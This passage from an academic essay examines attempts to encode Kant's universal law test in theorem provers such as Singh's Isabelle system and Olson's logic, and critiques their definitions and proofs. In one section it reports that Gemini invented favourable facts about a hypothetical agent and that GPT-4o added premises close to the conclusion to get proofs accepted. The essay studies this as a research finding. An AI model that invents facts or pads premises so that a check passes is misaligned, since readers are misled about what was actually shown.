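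They also argue that programming the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one, because a program follows if–then rules to reach goals. This confuses two kinds of condition. Kant's hypothetical imperatives depend on what the agent wants, as in "don't lie if you want to keep your credit". The rule "if somebody asks you a question, don't lie" also contains an "if", but it binds people regardless of what they want.

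Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack Kantian freedom but thinks they can still apply the universal law test. A child may tell the truth because her parents forbid lying, before she understands why, but her conduct still follows a moral principle. Sanwoolu therefore proposes treating AI systems as morally constrained but not morally accountable.

A program can represent an ethical theory without being one of the agents the theory applies to. When Singh's prover evaluates the maxim of a man who borrows money on a false promise, the maxim is the borrower's, and the prover needs no will of its own. When the rules control a machine, Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent and ask whether that person can ethically give the machine those rules. Manna and Nath's argument is a good reason not to say that a robot acts from duty, but it doesn't show that the rules inside the robot misrepresent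 Kant.

### Asking a language model to write it

Singh points out that a usable system would need a parser to turn real situations into maxims, and suggests that machine learning might help. The example is a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The parser would have to identify the circumstances (a war), the act (bombing a factory next to a hospital) and the goal (a quick end to the fighting). Language models can now write such maxims easily, but these may not be the right maxims.

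Sanwoolu is optimistic. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, use context to distinguish the "lies" in "Speak no lies" from the one in "He lies down", and Sanwoolu considers this functionally equivalent to practical judgment. But distinguishing two senses of a word is much easier than knowing which facts matter morally, as Sanwoolu's own trial shows. Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalized, and then asked for other possible maxims. Gemini gave four in all:

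| Harry's maxim, according to Gemini | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Probably fails |
| Use this oven because I can't afford a better one | Could pass or fail, depending on the framing |
| Use this oven just this once, and work towards something more sustainable | More likely to pass |

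Sanwoolu credits Gemini with simulating sensitivity to relevant facts when it mentions economic hardship. But the prompt contained nothing about Harry's finances or plans, so Gemini made up the circumstances that counted in his favor. "Just this once" is also the sort of condition that makes people worry about tailored maxims. This was one conversation with a 2024 model, so it can't show how often this happens.

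Two larger studies in 2026 used language models to write formal moral premises. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 short arguments, of which 47 used reasoning typical of bioethics and the rest used more general kinds. The model translated each argument's premises, conclusion and linking explanation into one of four logics, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, ended with a valid proof in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). Both models did poorly with first-order logic, which has no built-in operator for obligation. Translations into the more complex deontic logics, including the one Singh uses, were more prone to syntax errors.

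This success rate measures how often Isabelle accepted a proof, and a model can get a proof accepted by adding a moral principle. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that you should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. When the proof failed in the logic Singh uses, GPT-4o added the principle that the obligation to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. In standard deontic logic, it added the principle that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and something undercuts the reason against treating.

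Both additions are sensible, but they come close to assuming the conclusion. They are also different principles, so the choice of logic affected the ethics. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether people would find such additions the most natural. Anyone using this method to encode a theory should compare the final premises with the original ones and check whether the theory contains the new ones.

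In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) needed moral dilemmas to train a model on. They had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extract 185 from four classic novels and write each as a premise and two duties in simple true-or-false logic. The solver Z3 then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. This check sensibly excluded dilemmas with an easy compromise, but it doesn't compare the translation with the novel, so a model that wrote "steal" and "don't steal" for every story would pass each time.

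Neither of these studies involved writing maxims. Their formulas contain reasons, obligations and duties, but nothing that links an act to the agent's purpose, so the studies don't show how well current models would do at the task Singh describes. A direct test would give a model several true descriptions of the same act, have it write a maxim for each, run every maxim through the same encoding, and count how often the verdict changes.

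## Encoding the universal law test in a theorem prover

Theorem provers are good at finding contradictions, but only between formulas, and Kantians disagree about which formulas are supposed to conflict in the universal law test. This disagreement complicates automating the test, even though it looks like the easiest part of Kant's ethics to automate once someone has written down a maxim.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

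In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes logical, teleological and practical readings of the universal law test. All three condemn the lying promise. Kant writes that if everyone in need made such promises, this would make "the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it impossible", and the readings differ partly over which of these two impossibilities matters.

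On the logical reading, the problem is that the promise becomes impossible. Lenders would stop accepting promises to repay, and the practice of making them would end. The borrower is therefore trying to imagine a world in which he and everyone like him make promises that can no longer be made.

This works badly for acts that don't depend on a practice. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills a baby that cries at night more than average, so that she can get enough sleep. A world in which every such mother did this would be horrible but conceivable, because killing would still be possible. Paul Dietrichson, who raised a similar case, tried to deal with it at the next stage of Kant's test, which asks whether one could will a world that one can conceive. Korsgaard objects that this stage produces the wrong kind of duty. It yields duties like helping others, which the law can't enforce, whereas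 the law can and should enforce the duty not to murder a child.

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails the test if it would conflict with a purpose in nature once it became a universal law. Kant argues against suicide this way. He says self-love exists to preserve life, so a law by which people killed themselves out of self-love would turn that feeling against its own function. This argument doesn't rely on any practice, so it seems to cover killing as well. But a man who wants to die doesn't plan to use his instinct for self-preservation and needn't care whether it works. H. J. Paton replaced nature's purposes with a systematic harmony of human purposes, but he then had to assume that this harmony requires people to keep their promises. Someone encoding either version would have to supply a list of purposes, and the moral verdicts would depend mostly on that list.

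The practical reading uses only the purpose in the agent's own maxim. The borrower wants money, and false promises would no longer get him any if everybody in need made them. Korsgaard thinks the test catches acts that work only because they are exceptional, such as cheating on an entrance exam, because the exam would stop being used to select people if everyone cheated.

Some killings fail this test too. If you murder a rival to get a job, you want to keep the job, and you couldn't if everyone who wanted it were ready to murder you. But Korsgaard admits that the argument doesn't work for someone who kills out of hatred. He wants only his victim's death, and he can get it no matter how many other people kill for the same reason. The argument also doesn't work for a man who kills himself to escape his misery, which is awkward because suicide is one of Kant's own examples.

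Her main argument for the practical reading comes from Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives. To will an end, rather than just wish for it, is to think of yourself as causing it, which includes using the necessary means. The borrower relies on the principle that a false promise is a way to get cash. If he wills that everyone act as he does, he also wills a world in which that principle is false.

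The practical reading also handles an objection from F. H. Bradley, who argued that "succour the poor" contradicts itself because if everybody did so, no poor people would be left to succour. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve their poverty. A world without poverty achieves that purpose, so there's no contradiction.

Singh adopts the practical reading, calls it canonical, and describes the debate over the correct interpretation as close to settled. Korsgaard is more cautious. She finds language in Kant to support all three readings and defends the practical one mainly on philosophical grounds. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. So an encoding of the practical reading represents one respectable interpretation of Kant, and whoever writes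 it should name that interpretation.

### Mill's charge

John Stuart Mill argued that Kant fails to show any contradiction in everyone adopting outrageously immoral rules, and shows only that the consequences would be "such as no one would choose to incur". If Mill is right, the test is a form of rule utilitarianism, which judges a rule by the results of everyone following it. Ganascia's Kantian program is open to this objection because it rejects universal lying by ruling out a world without trust.

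Korsgaard argues that it would be circular to turn the bad consequences into a contradiction by defining a rational being as someone who opposes them. Kant wants to prove that a fully rational person would be moral, so he can't begin with an idea of rationality that already contains morality.

The practical reading gives Kantians a better reply. They consider what would happen if everyone made false promises only to find out whether the borrower would still get his money, not how pleasant that world would be. Some cases that pose serious problems for the practical reading also show that its test doesn't measure how bad the consequences are. The maxim of killing for revenge passes, although a world in which everyone acted on it would be terrible. The maxim of shopping early on Tuesdays to avoid the crowds seems to fail, since the shops would be crowded if everyone did the same, although nobody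 would be much worse off.

Mill's charge applies to an encoding if a formula marks some universalized worlds as bad, but not if the formulas only compare what happens in those worlds with the agent's purpose.

### Kroy and Powers

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of Kant's first two formulas in 1976. According to Singh, its central principle is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. Olson thinks Kroy formalized something closer to a Golden Rule, that you shouldn't do to others what you don't want done to yourself. On Singh's account, the principle captures Kant's opposition to making an exception of oneself, but it can't rule out any act by itself. It holds whether everyone may murder or nobody may.

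Thirty years later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways in which the categorical imperative might work in a machine:

- **Mere consistency:** The machine deduces actions straightforwardly from facts.
- **Commonsense practical reasoning:** The machine uses non-monotonic logic, as answer set programs do.
- **Coherence:** Ethical deliberation resembles belief revision, in which someone adjusts their existing beliefs to fit a new one.

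The choice matters for a concept like promising. Olson credits Powers with observing that such a concept survives occasional defeats, which is hard to express with only "all" and "some". People still believe promises after a few are broken, and there is no exact number of broken promises at which they stop.

Singh's system is closest to the first approach. Singh says that dyadic deontic logic answers Powers's call for non-monotonic reasoning, because an obligation can disappear when the context changes. This is only partly true, because although obligations can vary with context, adding a premise to an Isabelle proof never removes a conclusion. Isabelle also needs a separate proof that an action is permitted, whereas in an answer set program, failing to derive a prohibition can be enough.

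### Singh's definitions and axiom

Singh writes a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "In circumstances C, do act A for goal G". C and G are statements that can be true or false at each possible world. A has a gap for a person, so A(s) means that person s performs the act. Four definitions lead up to the axiom:

| Term | Condition, stated for every world | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s wills the maxim | C → A(s) | s performs the act whenever the circumstances hold |
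| The maxim is effective for s | s wills it ↔ G | The goal is achieved if and only if s wills the maxim |
| It is not universalizable for s | everyone wills it → it is not effective for s | It stops working if everyone adopts it |
| It is well-formed for s | not (C → G), and not (C → A(s)) | The circumstances don't already contain the goal or the act |

Singh's axiom prohibits a maxim for a person if it is well-formed for them but not universalizable. The act must achieve the agent's goal, whatever the goal is, but none of this assigns a value to an outcome, so Mill's charge doesn't apply. The axiom covers only contradictions involving the goal in the maxim, so it leaves out Kant's further test of what one could will.

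Singh added the requirement that maxims be well-formed after finding that the axiom is inconsistent without it. Singh's example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." The inconsistency probably arises because prohibiting this maxim would require people not to eat breakfast in circumstances where they are eating it, and Carmo and Jones's logic doesn't allow impossible obligations. Singh suggests that such a maxim can't guide action and is therefore the wrong kind of principle to test. This idea is plausible, and Singh reports that the philosophical literature doesn't discuss it.

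### Checking the definitions by hand

The well-formedness condition is much stronger than its description suggests. In this logic, denying "if C, then A" at a world asserts that C is true and A is false there. Singh denies both conditionals at every world, so a maxim is well-formed only if, at every world, its circumstances hold, the agent does not perform the act, and the goal is not achieved.

We can see what follows by taking an innocent maxim, "When it rains, I will carry an umbrella in order to stay dry":

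1. For the maxim to be well-formed, it must rain at every world, and at every world I must have no umbrella and get wet.
2. To will the maxim, I must carry an umbrella whenever it rains. At every world it rains and I have no umbrella, so I don't will it anywhere.
3. Since I don't will it, it is false at every world that everyone does.
4. The maxim is not universalizable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the maxim is not universalizable.
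5. By the axiom, it is prohibited for me to carry an umbrella in order to stay dry.

The argument uses only the fact that the umbrella maxim is well-formed, so it works for any well-formed maxim. As printed, the axiom therefore prohibits every maxim it applies to. It also applies only when the agent never performs the act at any world. If I carry an umbrella even once, my maxim is not well-formed and the axiom doesn't apply to it.

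Oddly, the umbrella maxim also counts as effective. At every world, I neither will the maxim nor stay dry, so "I will the maxim" and "I stay dry" always have the same truth value.

Two pieces of Isabelle output support this reading. To show that the axiom doesn't follow from the base logic, Nitpick had to find a well-formed maxim that isn't prohibited. It returned a model with one world and one person, in which the circumstances are true and the act and goal are both false, as the printed condition requires. The proof that lying is prohibited is more direct evidence, because Isabelle confirms without any premise about lying that the maxim is not universalizable.

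### Lies, jokes and the murderer

Singh's intended argument against lying is good. A lie is a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood, with a goal that requires somebody to believe it. Singh adds a "convention of trust", the premise that if everyone utters a particular statement as a falsehood, nobody will believe that statement. So if everyone told the lie, it wouldn't achieve its goal. The premise applies only when everyone tells the lie, so it avoids Powers's difficulty about practices that survive occasional breaches.

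Korsgaard distinguishes lies from jokes by pointing out that jokes are meant to amuse and don't depend on deception. Singh accordingly defines a joke as a falsehood whose goal doesn't require anyone to believe it.

The case of the murderer is more complicated. Critics of Kant argue that if everyone lied to murderers, the murderer would ignore your answer and search the house. Korsgaard replies that the murderer has to hide his purpose, so he must assume you don't know he is a murderer. He therefore has no reason to expect a lie, and yours would still work even if everyone lied to murderers.

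Singh supplies premises for each step. One is that Sara is safe only if Bill believes she isn't home, and another is that nobody believes a statement they think is a lie. The last premise, which Singh calls the heaviest, is that if a maxim is universal, people expect others to act on it whenever those others believe its circumstances hold. Together, these premises express Korsgaard's argument well.

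The proofs, however, don't use them. Isabelle requires the user to indicate which premises support each step, so we can compare the premises Singh lists with those the proofs cite:

| Verdict | Premises listed | Premises cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | The maxim is a triple and well-formed; it is a lie; the convention of trust; the circumstances always hold | The maxim is a triple and well-formed; the circumstances always hold; the axiom |
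| Joking is permissible | The same, with a joke in place of a lie | The maxim is a triple and well-formed; it is a joke |
| Lying to Bill is permissible | Bill's maxim and mine are well-formed; the three premises about belief; a murderer is at the door at every world | Bill's maxim is well-formed; a murderer is at the door at every world |

The first proof uses neither the premise that the maxim is a lie nor the convention of trust. It derives the prohibition from the maxim being well-formed rather than from Kant's reason for prohibiting lying, so the same proof would work for a well-formed maxim about umbrellas.

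The two permissions are harder to interpret. Both lemmas assume that the maxim is well-formed, so the axiom implies that it is prohibited. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the system can prove both that a joke is prohibited and that it isn't. This is possible only if the lemma's premises contradict each other or the axiom, and any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. If "permissible" means something else, an act can be both permissible and prohibited, so proving it permissible means little. Singh doesn't print the definition of `permissible`, but the proof doesn't support the verdict under either reading.

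The contradiction for jokes may come from how Singh formalizes "the goal requires belief". Suppose Singh writes it as "if the goal is achieved, somebody believes the statement". This conditional is always true for a well-formed maxim, because the maxim's goal is never achieved. Every well-formed falsehood then has a goal that requires belief, so no well-formed maxim is a joke, and the lemma assumes something impossible.

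A note in the code gives a different explanation for the verdict on Bill, which is that the common-sense premises are too weak to generate a prohibition and are therefore unused. On this account, lying to Bill is permissible because nothing shows that it's wrong. That would make sense in an answer set program with a rule that permits whatever the program can't show to be wrong. In Isabelle, weak premises explain only why a prohibition might be missing, and here one can be proved from the axiom and the premise that my maxim is well-formed.

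The proof reaches Korsgaard's verdict in the original case without using the fact that she thinks makes the lie permissible. If Bill instead announces that he has come to kill Sara, Korsgaard accepts that her argument no longer applies, and thinks that you should refuse to answer. But no premise of the proof concerns what Bill believes or what he thinks you know, so the same two premises would still yield the permission to lie.

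Singh's check that the axioms are consistent doesn't cover the extra premises of each lemma. Anyone using Isabelle for ethics should also use Nitpick to look for a model of those premises, or try to prove `False` from them. If `False` follows, the lemma establishes nothing about ethics.

### Repairing the definitions

Singh's description of a well-formed maxim suggests a simple repair. If the circumstances don't contain the act, they can hold without the act. So the test only needs *some* world where it rains and I have no umbrella, and *some* world where it rains and I get wet. In symbols, the negation moves outside "at every world".

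The other definitions then have to apply to one world at a time. Singh explains willing a maxim as acting on it at every world where its circumstances hold. On that definition, the repaired condition still guarantees a world where I don't act on the maxim, so I don't will it and everything is still prohibited. If I can instead will a maxim at one world and not at another, the test becomes sensible, because a maxim is then not universalizable if its goal fails at every world where everyone acts on it. The umbrella maxim passes as long as the model includes a rainy world where everyone carries an umbrella and I stay dry. Lying fails, and the proof now needs both the definition of a lie and the convention of trust.

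It also needs the premise that the circumstances always hold, which Singh calls a technical detail. This premise excludes worlds where the circumstances don't hold, in which everyone counts as willing the maxim without doing anything. Suppose my maxim is to lie for money when I am broke. In a world where I'm rich, everyone wills my maxim in this sense and I have money, so the maxim appears to work even when universal.

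But the same premise brings back Bradley's objection, because Singh's logic doesn't represent time. Take the maxim "When some people are poor, I will give to them so that nobody is poor." The circumstances and the goal can't both be true at the same world. If the circumstances hold at every world, the goal is never achieved, and giving to the poor is prohibited. Korsgaard answered that universal giving would achieve the goal. But this takes time, and a single world in the logic can't represent people who are poor now and comfortable later. Someone encoding the test could add time to the logic or let the goal refer to a later world.

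It is also unclear whether a failed maxim makes an act wrong altogether or only when done for the maxim's goal. The axiom covers every goal, including impossible ones. If I carry an umbrella in order to square the circle, I will never achieve my goal, so the maxim fails the repaired test. This is harmless if the test prohibits carrying umbrellas only for that purpose. But the operator O{A|B} has places only for an obligation and its context. If `prohibited` drops the goal, my maxim makes it wrong to carry an umbrella for any reason. Singh doesn't print the definition of `prohibited` in the paper either, so anyone who reuses the system should check it in the code.

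Even after these repairs, the axiom can only establish prohibitions, because it applies only to maxims that aren't universalizable. To prove that a joke is permissible, Singh would need a second axiom permitting universalizable maxims, or at least those that also pass Kant's further test. Without one, Nitpick can show at most that a prohibition doesn't follow. Olson also objects that Singh's definition of effectiveness doesn't fully express its causal nature. And since many more maxims meet the repaired condition, the encoder would have to rerun the consistency check.

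### The eight tests

Singh is unusual among encoders in trying to make fidelity measurable. The paper sets out eight properties that an encoding of the Formula of Universal Law should have, and compares three systems: the bare deontic logic, an Isabelle version of Kroy's principle, and Singh's own. These are the results Singh reports:

| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the base logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
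| An obligation on one person applies to everyone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Ought to do A and B" is equivalent to "ought to do A and ought to do B" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It prohibits acts that are impossible to universalize | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It represents maxims | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It can prohibit acts that rely on a convention, such as false promises | Fail | Fail | Pass |
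| It can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The choice of tests is reasonable. Singh justifies each one by appeal to Kant, his commentators or moral intuition, and the last two tests come from the debate between the logical and practical readings. Singh's example of a natural act is a mother who kills her crying child so that she can sleep. To want sleep, she must want to be alive, but if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her.

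Still, the perfect score is weak evidence. Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them while developing it, a method borrowed from software engineering. This is a sensible way to build a program, but it means that passing all eight tests shows mainly that the system does what Singh designed it to do. Kroy's principle wasn't developed against these tests, and the bare logic is a control that was never meant to represent Kant. The tests also overlap. Singh proves that any system with the property in the fourth row also has the one in the third, so the eight passes aren't all independent.

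More seriously, none of the tests checks whether the system avoids prohibiting an innocent act. Three of them check whether it can prohibit something, which an axiom that prohibits every well-formed maxim easily does. Singh's examples of permissible acts, the joke and the lie to Bill, aren't among the eight tests. A ninth test could have revealed the problem by giving the system the umbrella maxim, assuming that it is well-formed, and trying to prove in Isabelle that carrying an umbrella is prohibited.

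## Deriving the contradiction from willing and causation

Singh defines effectiveness by comparing when an agent wills a maxim with when its goal is achieved. In April 2026, Olson published the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which leaves effectiveness undefined. Olson instead tries to derive a contradiction from general rules about willing and causing. The contradiction is that a borrower who wills a world where everyone lies, and also wills to lie in that world, wills both that her lie will get her the money and that it won't.

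### Six rules and a test

The logic has a predicate `Does(a,b)`, which means that agent a performs action b, and three operators. `Wills(a,p)` means that a aims to make p true. `Causes(d,p)` means that the act or omission d brings about p. `For(d,p)` is the maxim "I will do d in order to achieve p". In the rules below, what is on the right of `⊢` follows from what is on the left.

| Rule | In symbols | Meaning |
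|---|---|---|
| R1 | `Causes(d,p) ⊢ d → p` | If an act causes p and the agent performs it, p is true |
| R2 | `Wills(a,p) ⊢ ¬Wills(a,¬p)` | Nobody wills a thing and its opposite |
| R3 | `p → q ⊢ Wills(a,p) → Wills(a,q)` | Whoever wills p also wills what follows from p |
| R4 | `⊢ Wills(a,p) → Alive(a)` | Only the living can will anything |
| R5 | `For(d,p) ⊢ d ∧ Wills(a,p)` | Acting for a purpose means doing the act and willing the purpose |
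| R6 | `For(d,p) ⊢ Causes(d,p)` | An act done for a purpose is a cause of it |

The paper's version of R4 is more general and allows willing to have several necessary conditions, but Olson spells out only being alive.

An algorithm then turns a maxim into a universal law. It replaces the agent, and every name in the purpose, with a variable that covers everyone or everything of that kind. It replaces any other name in the act with "some". Under this law, whoever wills such a purpose performs such an act. In Olson's example, Karli plans to make her friend Jan a false promise of repayment so that she can travel. Her maxim becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody".

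Removing names blocks one way of tailoring a maxim. Richard McCarty, in notes for students at East Carolina University, discusses the maxim of making a lying promise on Tuesday, August 21 to a man named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. Olson's algorithm replaces the name and the date with "somebody" and "some day", so the maxim is no easier to universalize than Karli's.

In Olson's test, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts and the assumptions that the agent wills the universal law and wills her maxim. The test judges the act and its purpose together, so it can forbid lying for money without forbidding every other use of the same words. In Singh's paper, it is unclear whether a prohibition includes the goal as well as the act.

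Olson claims to improve on Singh by treating effectiveness as causal, deriving contradictions from principles of the will, and distinguishing Kant's two kinds of contradiction. The first two changes do bring the encoding closer to Korsgaard's account of willing an end.

### The false promise, line by line

Olson gives Karli three pieces of background knowledge:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
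- **B2:** Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Karli wills the universal law. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so somebody makes a false promise.
2. By R3, Karli wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
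3. By B3 and R3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
4. By B2 and R3, she wills that promising gets nobody travel money. In particular, she wills that her false promise to Jan won't get her any.
5. By R2, she does not will that her false promise gets her the money.
6. Suppose she also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
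7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so her maxim is impermissible.

None of the premises marks lying as wrong, so the proof derives its verdict instead of assuming it. Line 4 has a small gap because B2 uses the term `promise(jan)`, while the maxim uses a different term, `falsePromise(jan)`. Rewording B2 to cover every kind of promise would close the gap.

B3 is a more serious problem, because it makes the universal law unnecessary for deriving the contradiction. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise (R5). By B3, nobody then believes promises, so by B2 her promise won't get her the money. But by R6 it does. The contradiction would arise even if Karli were the only liar in the world, whereas on Korsgaard's account the lie stops working only when everyone lies.

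Olson plans to allow for occasional breaches by adding quantifiers such as "few" and "most", but a simpler change would be enough for this proof. B3 could state that people believe promises to repay only if at least one person who wants travel money makes no false promise. Under the universal law, there is no such person, so the contradiction still follows. Karli's lie alone no longer produces it, as long as someone else who wants the money makes no false promise.

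### What Karli wills and what is true

In line 1, Karli only wills the universal law, but the proof concludes that somebody actually makes a false promise. R3 can repair this because, given B1, the law implies that somebody lies, so whoever wills the law wills that somebody lies.

But this repair, like lines 3 and 4, applies R3 to conditionals that hold only because of the background facts. The usual rule of this kind in modal logic covers only conditionals that logic alone can prove. Under that restriction the proof can't get past line 1. If R3 covers every true conditional, as the proof requires, it has absurd results:

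1. Karli has no travel money.
2. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so it is true that if Karli has travel money, she doesn't have it.
3. By R3, if she wills to have it, she wills not to have it.
4. By R2, she can't will both, so she doesn't will to have travel money.

The same argument shows that nobody can will anything that isn't already true, including a universal law. Suppose Karli takes a job to earn money for travel, while Peter, who also wants travel money, sells his bicycle instead. Then it is false that everyone who wants travel money takes a job, so Karli can't will that law, and the test forbids her to take the job. Almost any maxim fails once the background facts include someone who pursues the same purpose in another way.

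R6 is also too strong. If I act for a purpose, then I do the act (R5), the act causes the purpose (R6), and so the purpose is achieved (R1). This logic therefore rules out trying and failing, which is what John did when he tried to mislead Sally. Olson's argument for R6 supports only the weaker claim that a rational agent must *take* her act to be a cause of her purpose.

Both rules can be repaired. R6 could be weakened to conclude only that the agent wills her act to cause her purpose, provided the test also assumed that she acts on her maxim. R3 could be limited to what follows from a separate list of what Karli carries into the imagined world. The list would include how lenders react and what people want, but not what anybody does, since the universal law is supposed to change that. With these repairs and the weaker B3, the test still forbids the false promise, and Karli may take the job.

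Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics* argues that Kant's two main formulas are relative to the agent's beliefs. On that view, the list should contain what Karli believes about lenders, even if she is wrong. Two people with the same maxim could then get different verdicts because their beliefs differ.

### Murdering the other candidate

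Olson's second proof is about the murder of a rival for a job, an example adapted from Korsgaard. Karli's maxim is to murder Jan in order to be hired over her and securely possess the job. The universal law is that anyone who wants to be hired over somebody, and to be secure in the job, murders that person. Olson adds two premises:

- Murdering a rival gets you the job securely only if nobody murders you.
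- Somebody else wants to be hired over Karli.

In the imagined world, that other person murders Karli. Karli therefore wills both that her crime will give her a secure job and that it won't. Universalizing is essential to the contradiction, because the other person murders her only under the universal law.

Olson admits that the premise about a rival is strong, and defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody else wants her job. That uncertainty shows only that there may be a rival. The premise is still safe in this case, since Jan presumably wants the job herself. But if Karli murdered her uncle for his house, there might be nobody who wanted anything they would gain from Karli's death.

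The verdict also depends on naming Jan in the purpose. Suppose Karli's purpose is just to possess the job securely. Jan's name then appears only in the act, so the algorithm replaces it with "somebody", and the law becomes "everyone who wants to possess a job securely murders somebody". The rival has to murder someone, but not necessarily Karli, so no contradiction follows and the verdict is that the murder is permissible.

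Including security in the purpose is also open to question. Korsgaard argues that to want something is to want to be secure in having it, and that staying alive is a condition of having a job, so the test doesn't add an unrelated purpose. In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2018) doubts that a murderer's purpose always includes secure possession.

*Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* objects that even when the practical reading condemns a murder, it seems to misrepresent what is wrong with the murder. Olson's proof is a clear example, since the contradiction is about Karli's job security and doesn't depend on what she does to Jan. Changing a premise can't fix this, because Korsgaard's own argument has the same form. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in how Karli treats Jan needs to encode a different formula.

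### Refusing to help

The third maxim is never to help others, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everybody wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without someone else's help. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, then nobody helps Karli, so she isn't alive. But acting on her maxim involves willing its purpose (R5), and willing anything requires being alive (R4). She therefore wills both that she is alive and that she isn't.

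The proof works because leisure is a common purpose. If Karli refuses to help anyone because she wants more time for her stamp collection, the universal law affects only people who want time for stamp collecting. Everyone else can still help her, so her maxim passes.

A different kind of universal law would avoid this. In McCarty's notes at East Carolina University, a maxim that holds as a universal law is one that everyone has. Karli would then have to imagine a world in which everybody collects stamps and refuses to help, and her maxim would fail. Olson's premises about other people's wants would also be unnecessary. But this version forbids too much. *Universalizing as a Moral Demand* (Sensen, 2014) lists a standard objection that nobody would be allowed to become a doctor, because if everyone did, nobody would do the other jobs on which life depends. In Olson's version, only people who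 share the doctor's purpose become doctors.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

Olson classifies duties by the contradiction that produces them. A perfect duty comes from a contradiction in conception, in which Karli wills both that her act achieves its purpose and that it doesn't. An imperfect duty comes from a contradiction in the will, in which she wills both a necessary condition of willing and its opposite. By this standard, the duties not to make false promises and not to murder are perfect, and the duty to help is imperfect. Korsgaard similarly distinguishes thwarting the purpose in the maxim from thwarting a purpose that belongs essentially to the will.

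However, Olson's definitions as written don't separate the two. Each depends on whether a particular pair of conflicting statements can be derived from the test's assumptions. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so once a maxim fails the test, both pairs can be derived. Every wrong act then violates both a perfect and an imperfect duty. Someone encoding the test could avoid this by restricting R3 as above and leaving out R2 while classifying the maxim, so that conflicting aims don't yet count as a contradiction.

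Olson's logic would still misclassify the duty not to murder. Suppose Karli wants revenge and plans to murder Jan just so that Jan will be dead. The universal law is that anyone who wants somebody dead murders that person. Karli's plan would still work in that world, so there is no contradiction in conception. But if somebody wants Karli dead, they murder her, and with the premise that murder victims aren't alive, R4 produces a contradiction in the will. The logic can therefore condemn some revenge killings, which Korsgaard regards as a hard case for the practical reading. But it classifies the duty as imperfect, and Olson describes imperfect duties as commanding us only "to sometimes, and to some extent" do or omit something, whereas the duty not to murder always applies.

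Barbara Herman argued that a maxim of killing for convenience fails in the same way as a maxim of never helping. Since we may sometimes decline to help, it seems to follow that we may sometimes kill. Kleingeld calls this the Latitude Problem and replies that the argument confuses declining to help on some occasions with acting on a maxim of *not* helping. Someone who has adopted a maxim of helping others has some choice about when and how much to help, but nobody may ever act on a maxim of not helping or of killing for convenience.

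Olson's permissibility rule is already consistent with Kleingeld's view, because it forbids acting on any maxim that fails, whichever contradiction the maxim produces. Only the description of what an imperfect duty requires is mistaken. The latitude should apply to how Karli pursues an end she has a duty to adopt, not to how often she may act on a forbidden maxim.

### Helping others for the sake of leisure

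Olson defines doing an act for a purpose as obligatory if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. It is impermissible for Karli to help nobody for the sake of leisure, so the definition implies that she must help somebody for the sake of leisure.

This isn't what Kant meant. Sensen describes the positive duty towards others as a duty to make their ends one's own, provided those ends are not immoral. Someone who helps in order to have more free time is closer to Kant's self-interested shopkeeper.

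Karli may not even be able to fulfil Olson's obligation. By R6, she can help for the sake of leisure only if helping causes her to have leisure. If one of the background facts is that helping takes up her free time, then this maxim also produces a contradiction, which makes it both obligatory and impermissible.

Removing the purpose from the obligation would avoid these results, but Olson would need a further argument to show that Karli must help anyone. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* points out that a sleeping person complies with the ban on lying promises without adopting any maxim. Karli can likewise comply with Olson's ban and still never help anybody, provided the reason is something other than leisure.

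Many Kantians derive a duty to help. Herman argues that if we may not adopt the maxim "never help anyone", we must adopt its contradictory, "help some others sometimes". The paper replies that it is possible to adopt neither. For example, nobody alive today tortures baby dinosaurs, but nobody has adopted a maxim of never torturing them. Someone deciding whether to help also usually has more than two policies to choose from. An encoder who wants to derive the positive duty should therefore state the missing premise, for example that every agent must have some general policy on helping.

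### Permission as the absence of a contradiction

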